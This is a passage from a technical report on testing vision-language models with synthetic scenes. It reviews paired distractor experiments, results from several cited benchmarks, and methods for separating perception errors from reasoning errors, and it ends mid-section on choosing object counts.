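Scenes of five and 50 objects usually differ in more than the number of objects, so if a model does worse on the scene of 50, the extra objects may not be the reason. In a paired design, researchers keep the question, the relevant objects and the right answer the same, add only irrelevant material, and compare the model's answers before and after.

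Suppose a picture shows a grey cylinder with a red cube in front of it and a brown cube behind it, and the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" A second picture adds a green sphere off to one side, but the answer is still "brown". If a model answers correctly for the first picture and incorrectly for the second, either the sphere caused the error or the model's answers vary by chance. Many models give different answers to the same input, so researchers have to ask each question several times or average over many pairs of pictures.

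Comparing different scenes can't isolate the cause the way adding objects to a fixed question can. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *MosaicThinker* that in real videos of rooms, larger rooms usually contain more objects and take longer to film. When they sorted the questions in an existing video test by room size, InternVL3-8B's accuracy fell from 50.3% in the smallest rooms to 35.1% in the largest. In computer-generated rooms, where they could control size separately, it fell only from 52.0% to 46.8%. As the number of objects increased, accuracy fell sharply in both settings, from 53.2% to 32.5% in the real rooms and from 67.9% to 37.1% in the generated ones. Much of the apparent effect of room size in the real videos was therefore probably due to the objects in the larger rooms.

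Comparing answers to the same question with and without distractors also reveals changes that average accuracy hides. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without distractors and 74 with them. It may have lost six correct answers and gained none, or lost 16 and gained ten. *MoGround* (2026), which tests how pictures and captions interfere with each other, distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of originally correct answers that become wrong when material is added. This share is 7.5% in the first case and 20% in the second. The ten gains in the second case would suggest that the model was guessing on some questions.

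### Counting with and without distractors

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, followed the paired design closely. Their pictures are grids of 9 by 9 cells on a black background, with each object in its own cell so that none overlap. The baseline pictures contain one to nine large magenta circles and nothing else. They added one, five or nine distractors to these pictures and asked seven models "How many magenta circles are there?" The models had nine numbers to choose from, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percentages:

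| Model | No distractors | One | Five | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 73.7 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 73.3 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 |
| InternVL3 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| CoCa | 58.7 | 27.0 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 53.6 | 37.0 | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| CLIP | 18.0 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Average | 59.2 | 45.4 | 39.7 | 38.4 |

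On average, the first distractor lowered scores by 14 points, and the next eight lowered them by another seven. The baseline pictures contain only magenta circles, so a model can ignore the words "magenta circles" and still answer correctly by counting everything it sees. Adding one distractor makes that count wrong. Part of the first drop may therefore have occurred because the models were not picking out the circles in the baseline, rather than because the distractor made the circles harder to pick out.

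Qwen2-VL's scores fit this explanation. It lost 28 points when the first distractor was added and no more when the next eight were. It also did worst with small red stars, the distractors least like the target, so confusion between similar objects is unlikely to be the main cause. PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-OneVision lost less with the first distractor but kept losing points as more were added, which looks more like difficulty with crowded pictures.

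Alghisi and colleagues used four kinds of distractor: small red stars, large red stars, large magenta stars and large red circles. The question mentions only colour and shape, so the red stars are inert distractors, while the magenta stars and red circles are competing ones. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% at baseline to 44.3% with the inert kinds and 38.0% with the competing kinds. Competing distractors lowered accuracy more, as expected, but the drop with inert ones was about 70% as large. Accuracy was lowest with the red circles, at 36.1%.

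InternVL3 scored higher when the pictures contained distractors, except when the distractors were red circles, which lowered its score by two points. The reason is unclear, but a benchmark designer evidently can't assume that an irrelevant object will make a question harder for every model.

### InfiniBench's results by task

*InfiniBench* (Wang, Xue and Gao, November 2025) reported how five models performed with increasing amounts of irrelevant furniture and other objects in a room. The paper also introduced the generator on which *MosaicThinker* based its synthetic rooms. The generator turns a written description into a furnished 3D room, then films it along a path designed to give a clear view of every object that matters to the question.

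The models had three tasks: measuring an object, counting the objects of one kind, and giving the order in which three objects appear in the video. The table shows scores in percentages, first with the fewest irrelevant objects and then with the most:

| Model | Measurement | Counting | Order of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 → 66.4 | 70.6 → 66.9 | 87.9 → 56.2 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 → 41.3 | 57.3 → 54.1 | 47.8 → 26.7 |
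| LLaVA-Video-7B | 47.2 → 45.0 | 56.0 → 54.2 | 50.2 → 29.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.4 → 47.8 | 53.0 → 52.1 | 79.8 → 47.0 |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 57.2 → 56.9 | 69.1 → 65.4 | 85.1 → 49.2 |

When irrelevant objects were added, no model lost more than 4.5 points on measurement or counting, but every model lost at least 21 points on order of appearance, and Cambrian-S lost almost 36. Wang and colleagues call the overall effect slight, which is fair for measurement and counting but not for order of appearance.

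Wang and colleagues examined the models' reasoning and concluded that the likely cause was incorrect object reference, meaning that a model mistakes another object for the one the question describes. This could explain why performance fell most on the order task, where a model must identify three objects correctly and gets no credit for a partly correct order. The measurement task is scored by how close the answer is, so a model that picks the wrong chair can still score well if the two chairs are about the same height.

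A drop in accuracy at identifying single objects could cause a much larger drop in the score. If a model identifies each object correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it identifies all three with probability p³. By this rough calculation, which ignores lucky guesses and mistakes about time, Gemini's fall from 87.9% to 56.2% would require p to fall only from 95.8% to 82.5%.

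Wang and colleagues wanted to vary the irrelevant objects while leaving the relevant ones unchanged, but this is hard to do completely in a video. The camera's route must avoid the furniture and give a clear view of each object, so a fuller room can change the route and therefore the video, which could affect the order task in particular. The clutter levels are also too broad to show how many distractors a model can tolerate. In the example rooms, objects occupy less than 10% of the room at the "low" level and more than 50% at the "high" level.

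### Lower accuracy without longer reasoning

People usually take longer to search a crowded picture. Bae, Ok and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, 2025) tested whether models also reason for longer when a picture contains distractors. Their benchmark, Idis, adds one to four distractors to photographs and the diagrams of maths problems. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering.

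In the photograph task, a model must decide which of nine categories, such as bird, fish or vehicle, the main object belongs to. An AI image editor added the distractors, and people checked that the original object was still intact and in view. Bae and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distractor:

| Kind | In a photograph | In a problem about a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | a birdcage near a bird | another circle |
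| Conflicting | a birdcage near a vehicle | a quadrilateral |
| Irrelevant | a television | a table of data |

Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose, although in the maths task the first distractor caused most of the drop. In the photographs, conflicting distractors lowered accuracy the most, while aligned ones had little or no effect. In the maths task, irrelevant tables lowered accuracy the most, and Bae and colleagues suggest this is because tables look so unlike geometry problems.

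The labels also mean different things in the two tasks. A birdcage next to a car suggests the wrong answer "bird", which is one of the options, but a quadrilateral next to a circle doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer to a question about the circle. There is therefore little reason to expect the same kind of distractor to be worst in both tasks.

The models didn't reason for longer when distractors were added to the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 397 tokens with one distractor and 361 with four. In Wick's letter search, by contrast, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each added letter. A model has to consider the other letters in a search, but it can answer a question about the main object without going through the distractors one by one.

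Irrelevant sentences in a maths problem had a different effect from irrelevant diagrams. Qwen3-VL's reasoning grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words as the number of irrelevant sentences rose from one to four. The model mentioned these sentences in nearly every answer, but mentioned the added diagrams in only about a quarter of its answers. The length of a model's reasoning therefore does not reliably show whether a visual distractor has done harm.

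In the photograph task, the content of the reasoning changed. Bae and colleagues counted the features that Qwen3-VL mentioned and found that more of them belonged to distractors as the number of distractors rose. When less than 20% of the features belonged to distractors, the model was right more than 97% of the time, and when over half did, it was almost always wrong. To test whether the words describing these features influenced the answer, they blocked the model's attention to those words while it wrote its final answer. Accuracy rose when they blocked the distractors' features and fell when they blocked the target's.

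Some of these errors may occur because the added object makes the question ambiguous. In one example, Qwen3-VL correctly classified a ray as a fish, but after the editor added a tyre, it treated the tyre as more prominent and answered "vehicle". If the tyre is large enough, it is debatable which object is the main one. In a separate test, R1-OneVision scored 92.9% with small distractors and 88.3% with large ones. A question about "the cube behind the cylinder" doesn't have this problem, because a tyre can't become the right answer however large it is.

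The photographs without distractors are a flawed baseline because they are 224 pixels wide, while the versions edited to include distractors are 1,024 pixels wide. When Bae and colleagues varied the size of the edited pictures, models reasoned longer and made more errors on the smallest ones. Going from no distractors to one therefore also raises the resolution, which may hide some of the harm the distractor causes. Comparing one distractor with four avoids this problem because all those pictures are the same size.

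### When the added objects are relevant

Studies that vary the number of objects don't always vary the number of distractors. An early example is the PSVRT test, which Ricci, Kim and Serre built from small pixel patterns on a blank background (*Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, 2018). A network had to learn to tell either whether the patterns lined up horizontally or vertically, or whether at least two of them were identical. Both tasks used the same pictures and only the question changed, which is the reverse of the paired distractor design.

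Ricci and colleagues varied the number of patterns from two to six and the width of the picture from 30 to 180 pixels. For each setting, they trained new copies of a small convolutional network on 20 million pictures. The network learnt the spatial task quickly and almost perfectly in every setting. It found the same-different task harder, and its final accuracy fell as they added patterns or enlarged the picture. With pictures wider than 60 pixels, more than half of the training runs never did better than chance.

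Any of the additional patterns could be part of a matching pair, so they were not distractors. Going from two patterns to six raises the number of possible pairs from one to 15. Enlarging the picture did more to prevent learning than adding patterns did, even though it added no objects. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learnt a separate template for each relative position of two patterns, and a larger picture allows many more positions. A generator that enlarges its pictures to make room for distractors could therefore make a task harder through the picture size as well as the distractors.

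PSVRT measured how easily a network learns a task, not how much distractors disturb a network that has already learnt it. Researchers also drew broader conclusions from it than later evidence supports. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, they cited this line of work as evidence that networks without feedback connections cannot learn same-different relations. But *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* notes that deeper networks of the same general type later exceeded 99% accuracy on a same-different task from SVRT, the test PSVRT was based on.

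Adding relevant objects can also make a task easier. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test of spatial memory. A model sees a computer-generated landscape and must find the same place among four pictures, usually taken from another direction. Frey made landscapes with one, two, four and six landmarks, which are relevant because their layout identifies the place.

When the direction changed, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 15% with one landmark to 75% with six (guessing would give 25%). Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose from 30% to 100% when the direction stayed the same, but only from 12% to 19% when it changed.

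These scores come from different landscapes, and adding landmarks also made the wrong options less like the right one. Frey measures the difference between two layouts by rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible, then averaging the remaining distances between matching landmarks. With only one landmark, rotation removes every difference except the landmark's distance from the centre. The median wrong option differed from the right one by 0.9 metres with one landmark and by 28.6 metres with six. GPT-5.6 may have improved because the options were easier to tell apart.

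Frey tested the effect of the answer options separately with a paired comparison that changed only the wrong options and kept the landscape, the viewing directions and the position of the right answer the same. When the median distance to the nearest wrong option rose from 6.8 to 31.4 metres, accuracy from new directions rose from 39% to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 31% to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna. None of the open models improved significantly. Changing the wrong options can therefore greatly improve the two stronger models' accuracy even when no landmarks are added.

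### What a drop can prove

A reliable drop in accuracy in a paired test means the added objects caused errors, but it doesn't show how. A sphere added to the scene with the cylinder could hide part of the brown cube. If the camera has to move back to fit the sphere in, every object appears smaller in the image. The sphere could also crowd its neighbours, become another candidate for the target or anchor, or give the model more to search. A model that can identify "behind" correctly could still fail for any of these reasons, or because it mixed up the objects' colours.

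A careful design can exclude some of these causes. In Alghisi and colleagues' pictures, the distractors can't hide or shrink the circles because every object has its own cell in a grid of fixed size. But crowding is still possible. A picture with nine circles and nine distractors has objects in 18 of its 81 cells, and a model may have trouble distinguishing neighbouring objects.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead added whole irrelevant images, which left the relevant picture unchanged. The accuracy of three open models still fell by an average of 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 points with five. Five plain black images lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the images' content rather than the longer input. Added objects have no equally clean control, because even a blank shape takes up space in the scene and can hide something.

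A drop in accuracy can also mean that the question has become a better test. If the brown cube is the only cube in the scene, a model can identify it without using the relation. Once the designer adds a red cube in front of the cylinder, the model needs the relation to tell the two cubes apart. If its accuracy then falls, the higher score on the first picture may have overstated its ability to use the relation.

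Stable accuracy is ambiguous too, because a model can keep answering correctly without using the relation in the question. If it finds "the small sphere left of the blue cube" by choosing the leftmost small sphere, adding small spheres to the right of the cube doesn't change its answer.

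## Telling recognition errors from reasoning errors

A system can answer wrongly because it misperceived an object, or because it perceived every object correctly and reasoned badly. A simple formula shows why its score can't separate the two:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) r pⁿ

Here n is the number of relevant objects, p is the chance that the system perceives any one of them correctly, r is the chance that it then reasons correctly, and g is the chance that a guess is correct. The system answers correctly if it perceives all n objects correctly and reasons correctly. Otherwise it guesses.

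Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, so g is 0.5, and a system reasons perfectly but perceives each object correctly 97% of the time. Its accuracy is 95.6% with three relevant objects and 86.9% with ten. A system with perfect perception would get the same scores if it reasoned correctly 91% of the time with three objects and 74% with ten.

If p and r stayed constant, researchers could separate them by varying n. Once scores are corrected for guessing, each extra relevant object multiplies the score by p, while r lowers every score by the same proportion. But p tends to fall as scenes contain more objects. Suppose p is 0.99 with three relevant objects and 0.97 with ten, and r is 0.9 in both cases. A researcher who assumed p was constant would estimate r at 0.98 and miss most of the reasoning errors.

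The formula also assumes that errors on different objects are independent. Binding errors break this assumption, because a system that swaps the colours of two objects gets both wrong at once. Suppose ten objects form five pairs, and the system swaps the colours within each pair 3% of the time. It perceives each object correctly 97% of the time, and it gets all ten right 86% of the time (0.97⁵). With independent errors, it would get all ten right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The system's accuracy is therefore 92.9%, compared with 86.9% if the errors were independent.

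Errors about the positions of different objects may be linked too. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to read the order of three objects from a model's internal representation of a picture. The classifiers also worked on the representation of the background, so the model stores information about the objects' positions there as well. Strengthening this position signal across the whole picture corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on ordinary photographs. A weak signal could therefore cause errors about several objects at once.

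The assumption about guessing is also a simplification. A system that mistakes a red cube for a blue one may answer confidently instead of guessing. If every such mistake led to a wrong answer, a perfect reasoner with p = 0.97 would score 73.7% with ten relevant objects, not 86.9%. The formula helps identify which causes could explain a score, but calculating p or r from real scores requires additional tests.

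### Replacing the picture with a list of objects

If a system receives a correct list of the objects instead of a picture, p is effectively 1. Any remaining errors should come from reasoning or from misunderstanding the question. This test is easy to run on generated scenes because the scene graph already contains the list.

On CLEVR, Santoro and colleagues' Relation Network scored 96.4% from lists of each object's attributes, including 3D coordinates, and 95.5% from pixels. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that about four fifths of the errors made from pixels would remain with perfect perception.

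The difference is too small to support that estimate. Santoro and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of input, and the pixel version scored 96.8% on another set of pictures, slightly more than the list version's 96.4%. After examining the pixel version's mistakes, they suspected that it failed mainly when objects were heavily hidden or the question required precise positions. A correct list should remove both problems, yet the list version made almost as many errors, possibly on different questions.

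A list can also make the reasoning easier. If it gives coordinates, the system can decide "left of" by comparing two numbers instead of judging positions from the image. This is a problem only if working out relations from the image counts as reasoning, because the system can then answer without using part of the ability that the test is meant to measure. Ke and colleagues count it as perception.

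But a list may leave out information needed to answer the question. Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, used existing software to turn videos of rooms into lists of objects, each with a name, a position and a size. On questions about relative direction, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.0% with the list alone and 72.0% with the video alone. But it did much worse with the list on the order in which objects appear (39.0%, compared with 76.0% with the video) and on counting (32.6%, compared with 62.3%). The lists didn't record when each object came into view, and they missed some objects and included others twice.

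A generator's own list of objects includes every object in the scene, but it can still lack information needed to answer a question. In CLEVR, "behind" depends on the viewing direction, so a system given 3D coordinates also needs the camera's direction to determine which object is behind another.

### Describing the picture first

Researchers can also have a model describe the picture in words and then reason using the description. If a better description leads to more correct answers, poor perception probably caused some of the errors.

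In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this on three tests of abstract reasoning. In Mini-ARC, a model sees pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In Bongard-LOGO, it must find what a set of line drawings has in common. In ACRE, it sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what new combinations will do.

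A model described each image separately, so the descriptions couldn't reveal a rule that is visible only by comparing images. The reasoning model then received both the images and the descriptions. When GPT-4o did both jobs, its score rose from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO.

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also varied which model wrote the descriptions. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, scored 22.0% from the images alone and 34.5% with its own descriptions. It scored 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions, not far below GPT-4o's 93.0% from the images alone. Most of the gap between the two models therefore seems to come from differences in perception.

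Wang and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Test and model | Input | Correct | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | images only | 6 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | with its own descriptions | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | images only | 62 | 32 | 6 |
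| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | with its own descriptions | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | images only | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | with its own descriptions | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | with GPT-4o's descriptions | 41 | 0 | 9 |

Perception accounts for 103 of the 120 errors that the models made from images alone, but this share overstates how much accuracy would improve with better perception. On Mini-ARC, giving the models descriptions reduced perception errors by 15, but correct answers rose by only seven and reasoning errors rose by eight. Counting only the earliest mistake had hidden these reasoning errors, because a model's reasoning about a grid can't be fairly tested when it has misread the grid.

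Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the improvement from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception. They reason that the puzzles stay the same, but their instructions told the model to look for features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. A description that groups nine green cells into one object already contains some of the abstraction that the puzzle requires. Writing the description also gives the model more text in which to work towards an answer.

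GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also out of date, and the benefit may not carry over to newer models. Kocour and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to list the objects in each room before showing it the questions. It listed about 120 objects per room, with positions and sizes, but its answers were no more accurate than with the video alone. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model's own description can't correct what the model has misperceived.

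### Swapping in a stronger describer or a stronger reasoner

Replacing only the describer, as Wang and colleagues did on ACRE, tests only perception. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, also replaced the reasoner. They collected the questions that each of four models got wrong on 17 benchmarks, then used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna in two roles.

Yang and colleagues tested perception by having a stronger model describe the image without seeing the question, then having the original model try again with that description. They tested reasoning by having the original model write the description and a stronger model answer from it. They counted success in the reasoning test only if the stronger model could also answer from the image itself, so that they wouldn't blame the original model's reasoning for a question the stronger model couldn't handle either.

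The results depended on the model as well as the benchmark, so a benchmark's name doesn't reliably show why a particular model fails on it. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, better reasoning corrected more errors for two Qwen models, while better perception corrected far more for Gemma 3 27B. The two were about equal for Llama 4 Scout. On MathVista, better perception corrected more errors for all four models, even though the benchmark is meant to test mathematical reasoning.

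The two counts of rescued errors may overlap, because either kind of help may rescue the same question. The comparison is also biased towards perception failures. The original model retries a question using descriptions from two stronger models, both with and without the image, so the question has four chances to count as a perception failure but only two to count as a reasoning failure. If every attempt were an independent guess among four options, at least one of four attempts would succeed 68% of the time, compared with 44% for two attempts.

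The method also depends on descriptions that preserve what the model recognized in the image. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model. That is reassuring for broad benchmarks, but an average over 17 of them could hide larger losses on spatial questions. For example, "a red cube near a grey cylinder" may describe a scene accurately but omit which object is farther back.

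Generated images allow a more direct comparison, between a model's own description and a correct one. If the description's form has no effect of its own, the correct version gives accuracy A = g + (1 − g)r. The model's own version gives B = g + (1 − g)r pⁿ, so

pⁿ = (B − g) / (A − g).

For example, if g = 0.5 and a model scores 90% with correct descriptions and 80% with its own, it perceived everything it needed 75% of the time.

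Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, using generated images of imaginary animals that each combine a shape, a texture and a pattern. A model sees one animal that belongs to an unknown category and several that don't, and has to work out which feature defines the category. Many models failed even when they received the correct features as text, especially if they had to combine evidence from several of the excluded animals. Others did well with the correct features but much worse with the features they had identified themselves.

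Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% when given the images and GPT-6.1 Terra scored 88.6%, where guessing would give 50%. None of the 16 open models scored above 67.1%. Both leading models did best when shape defined the category (96.2% for Gemini) and worst when pattern did (82.0%). The same process of elimination leads to the answer in both cases, so patterns may be harder to perceive. But the models may also expect a new kind of animal to have its own shape.

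### Checking recognition separately

Another approach keeps the picture and asks simple questions about its objects. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used such questions as a control. Its main test, Common-O, shows two pictures of three to seven objects each and asks which objects appear in both. An answer counts only if the whole set is right. The control shows one picture and asks whether a particular object is in it.

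| Model | One object in one picture | All objects common to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 35.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| PerceptionLM-8B | 84.6% | 1.9% |

Ross and colleagues conclude that the models can perceive the objects but struggle to reason across scenes. The control scores are too low to support that conclusion. Guessing would give 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common, and the main test requires many such judgements at once. In the published examples, a model must choose from seven objects. If GPT-4o judged each correctly 77.3% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all seven right only 16% of the time, even with perfect reasoning.

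GPT-4o actually scored 35.1%, more than twice as much. Its errors may be concentrated in a few difficult pictures, or it may recognise more than yes-or-no questions show. Either way, the gap between 77% and 35% isn't evidence of bad reasoning.

PerceptionLM-8B is different, because it scored 1.9% where the same calculation predicts 31%. Recognition errors are unlikely to explain so large a gap, but reasoning errors may not explain it either. In a random sample of mistakes, the two PerceptionLM answers were both "A, B, C", the example answer in the instructions. If the model copied the example, those mistakes were neither recognition errors nor reasoning errors.

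Accuracy was even lower on a harder version of the test with 8 to 16 objects in each picture, where Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 35.1% to zero. Scoring again required a perfect list, so longer lists alone could cause much of that drop.

A designer can try to prevent recognition errors, rather than measure them, by choosing objects that the model can recognize. For *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2026), Fu, Goldberg and colleagues selected 42 everyday objects that both of their models could name when shown one at a time. Each test picture has six of these objects: one near the middle, one in each of four directions around it, and a distractor at least 300 pixels from the rest. After four examples of a relation such as "above", the model has to name the object that has the same relation to the central one.

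Qwen3-VL-4B was right 26.8% of the time and OpenFlamingo-4B 9.7%. Choosing at random among the four surrounding objects would give 25%, so Qwen's score is about what we would expect from a model that can identify the objects near the centre but not the relation to use. The relation isn't stated in words, so the model may have failed to infer it from the examples, even if it could detect which object was above which.

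OpenFlamingo scored less than half of what it would get by naming one of the other five objects at random, so it must often have named the central object or something that wasn't in the picture. Screening objects one at a time therefore didn't ensure that the model could use their names in a full scene.

An experiment on Qwen3-VL suggests that some of the model's errors came after recognition. Fu and colleagues extracted a pattern of internal activity for each relation and added it to the model's activity at the last word of the question, after the model had processed the picture. For diagonal relations such as "above left", they combined the patterns for simpler relations, and accuracy rose from 28.7% with four examples to 45.1% with the added pattern. The pattern contains nothing about the particular picture, so the model must already have had the information it needed to answer many of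 the questions it had been getting wrong.

A model that passes a single-object check may still confuse objects when a picture contains several. In Campbell and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V made mistakes in listing features only when all the pairs of objects were in one picture. *SpatiaLab* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer models, which reliably recognise object categories and colours but make mistakes when they have to combine several cues, such as assigning an attribute to the wrong object or misjudging where an object is.

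A stricter check is to ask the model for the colour, shape and position of every relevant object in the full scene, and then measure accuracy only on the relational questions for which it got all of these right. That accuracy should be close to g + (1 − g)r. However, the selected scenes will tend to have fewer and less similar objects, so r might be lower in the excluded scenes. Asking for attributes directly is also better than asking yes-or-no questions, because a model is less likely to pass by guessing.

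### Adding known errors to a correct list

Kocour and colleagues gave models 32 frames of video of a room and a correct list of its objects, with the size and position of each. They then changed one thing in the list to measure how much a particular perception error would hurt performance. The models answered 800 questions from VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about rooms.

The correct list alone showed that models with similar scores can have different problems:

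| Model | Video only | Video and correct list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 | 51.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored almost the same from the video alone. With the correct list, GPT-5 scored nearly 20 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B, so more of its errors had come from misjudging where things were. Qwen3-VL-8B still gave many wrong answers when it had all the measurements. Qwen3-VL-32B gained the least, but Kocour and colleagues ran it without step-by-step reasoning and limited its answers to 64 tokens, which left little room for calculation.

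The objects' locations seem to have mattered more than their identities. When Kocour and colleagues removed positions and sizes from the lists their software made, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 8.6 points lower than with the full lists, and lower than with the video alone.

They then tested the effect of individual errors on questions about specific objects. The table shows how many percentage points Gemini 3.8 Flash lost compared with the correct list:

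| Change to the correct list | All questions | Numerical answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the question removed | 17.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |
| Object in the question listed twice | 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.1 |
| Object in the question doubled in size | 23.9 | 45.7 | 2.1 |
| Object in the question moved by 1 metre | 14.5 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| Unrelated objects added | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| List removed | 26.2 | 36.4 | 15.9 |

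The same mistake can affect some questions much more than others. Doubling an object's size lowered scores by 45.7 points on numerical questions but made no significant difference on multiple-choice ones, which were about directions, routes and which object is closer. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses a single value of p for each object. The answer depends on whether the model has correctly perceived the property that the question relies on.

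The models could still see the video, so these figures don't measure reasoning from a list alone. If an object was removed from the list, for example, a model could look for it in the frames. But Gemini often followed the list over the video. When Kocour and colleagues knew which way an error in the list should push the answer, Gemini's answer moved that way 66.4% of the time, compared with 21.5% for its answers from the video alone.

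The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 points lower with a list from a different room than with no list. So a model that answers wrongly from a faulty list may be reasoning well from false information. Researchers can check this on generated scenes by computing the answer the faulty list implies and comparing it with the model's answer.

Adding unrelated objects lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 1.7 points. For Flash-Lite, lengthening the list by half with such objects had no significant effect, and neither did removing half of the objects that the question didn't mention. In a list, an extra object can't hide its neighbours, make them look smaller or have its colour mistaken for theirs. If irrelevant objects lower scores more in a picture than in a list, the additional errors are probably perceptual.

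This evidence covers only inert distractors, because the added objects belonged to categories that appeared in neither the room nor the question. A second copy of an object, placed about 60 centimetres from the original, came closest to a competing distractor. It made no significant difference on multiple-choice questions, but a copy that close would often lead to the same answer. A test for scenes like CLEVR's would need to add true competing distractors, such as a red cube when the question is about a blue one, and compare their effect in the list with their effect in the picture.

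## Setting the limits on object and distractor numbers

The conditions in a question determine the minimum number of objects in a scene, and what a system can recognise should determine the maximum, but designers have usually chosen their limits in other ways. The table compares seven tests, two of which this report has not yet described. *QLEVR* (Li and Søgaard, 2022) extends CLEVR to questions about quantities, such as whether most of the cyan cubes are to the right of the yellow sphere. Each scene shows a desk with 1 to 5 flat panels, with 1 to 10 objects on each panel and 1 to 12 on the rest of the desk. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025) uses drawings of flat shapes to trace how a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, processes objects and relations.

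| Test | Objects per scene | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3 to 10 | none given for the range, though the shapes are simple to make recognition easier |
| Sort-of-CLEVR | 6 | one object in each of six colours, so that a colour always identifies one object |
| ReaSCAN | up to 16 | room for some competing distractors on a grid of 36 cells |
| Fu and colleagues' function-vector scenes | 6 | a central object, one in each of four directions, and a distant distractor |
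| Geetha and colleagues' shapes | 2 to 5 | clean layouts that make the model's attention easier to analyse |
| QLEVR | 2 to 62 | none given, though questions about "most" or "all but two" need groups of objects |
| InfiniBench | 5 to 50 | to measure how accuracy changes with the number of objects |

Sort-of-CLEVR and the function-vector scenes use fixed numbers of objects, which follow directly from their questions. The other tests use ranges, and their designers say little about why they chose those limits. None of the reasons they give is based on measuring how many objects the tested systems could recognise.

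### What goes wrong at each end

If pictures contain too few objects, a system can get a perfect score without the ability being tested. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained five models to answer questions such as "Where is the red square?" by choosing one of nine regions of the picture. After training on pictures with a single object, CLIP, an older model, scored 100% on new single-object pictures. When the new pictures also had five distractors, it scored 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. CLIP had learnt to locate the only object in the picture, which doesn't require reading the object's name.

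With too many objects, scores can be too low to be informative. On QLEVR's true-or-false questions, a text-only language model scored 65.8%, and the best system given the images scored 66.5%. Li and Søgaard suggest that the image features contained little information useful for counting in complex scenes. But most questions are 30 to 40 words long and some combine four quantities, so the systems may have failed to understand the questions. Testing the same questions on easier scenes would have helped to separate these causes.

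Adding objects also changes how visible each one is. If the camera moves back to keep the same spacing between objects, going from 10 objects to 40 halves each object's width in the image and leaves it with a quarter of its pixels. If the camera stays where it is, the gaps shrink and more objects hide one another.

Relations become ambiguous too. Suppose that objects stand at random depths and that "behind" is unclear whenever two of them are within 2% of the scene's depth. The chance that a scene of n objects has no unclear pair is

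(1 − 0.02(n − 1))ⁿ.

The chance that a random layout has the required margin between every pair of objects is 88% for three objects, 14% for ten and less than 0.01% for twenty. A generator that requires this, as CLEVR's does, would therefore reject almost every random layout of twenty objects. It can avoid this by requiring the margin only for pairs that matter to the question.

### The fewest objects for a one-relation question

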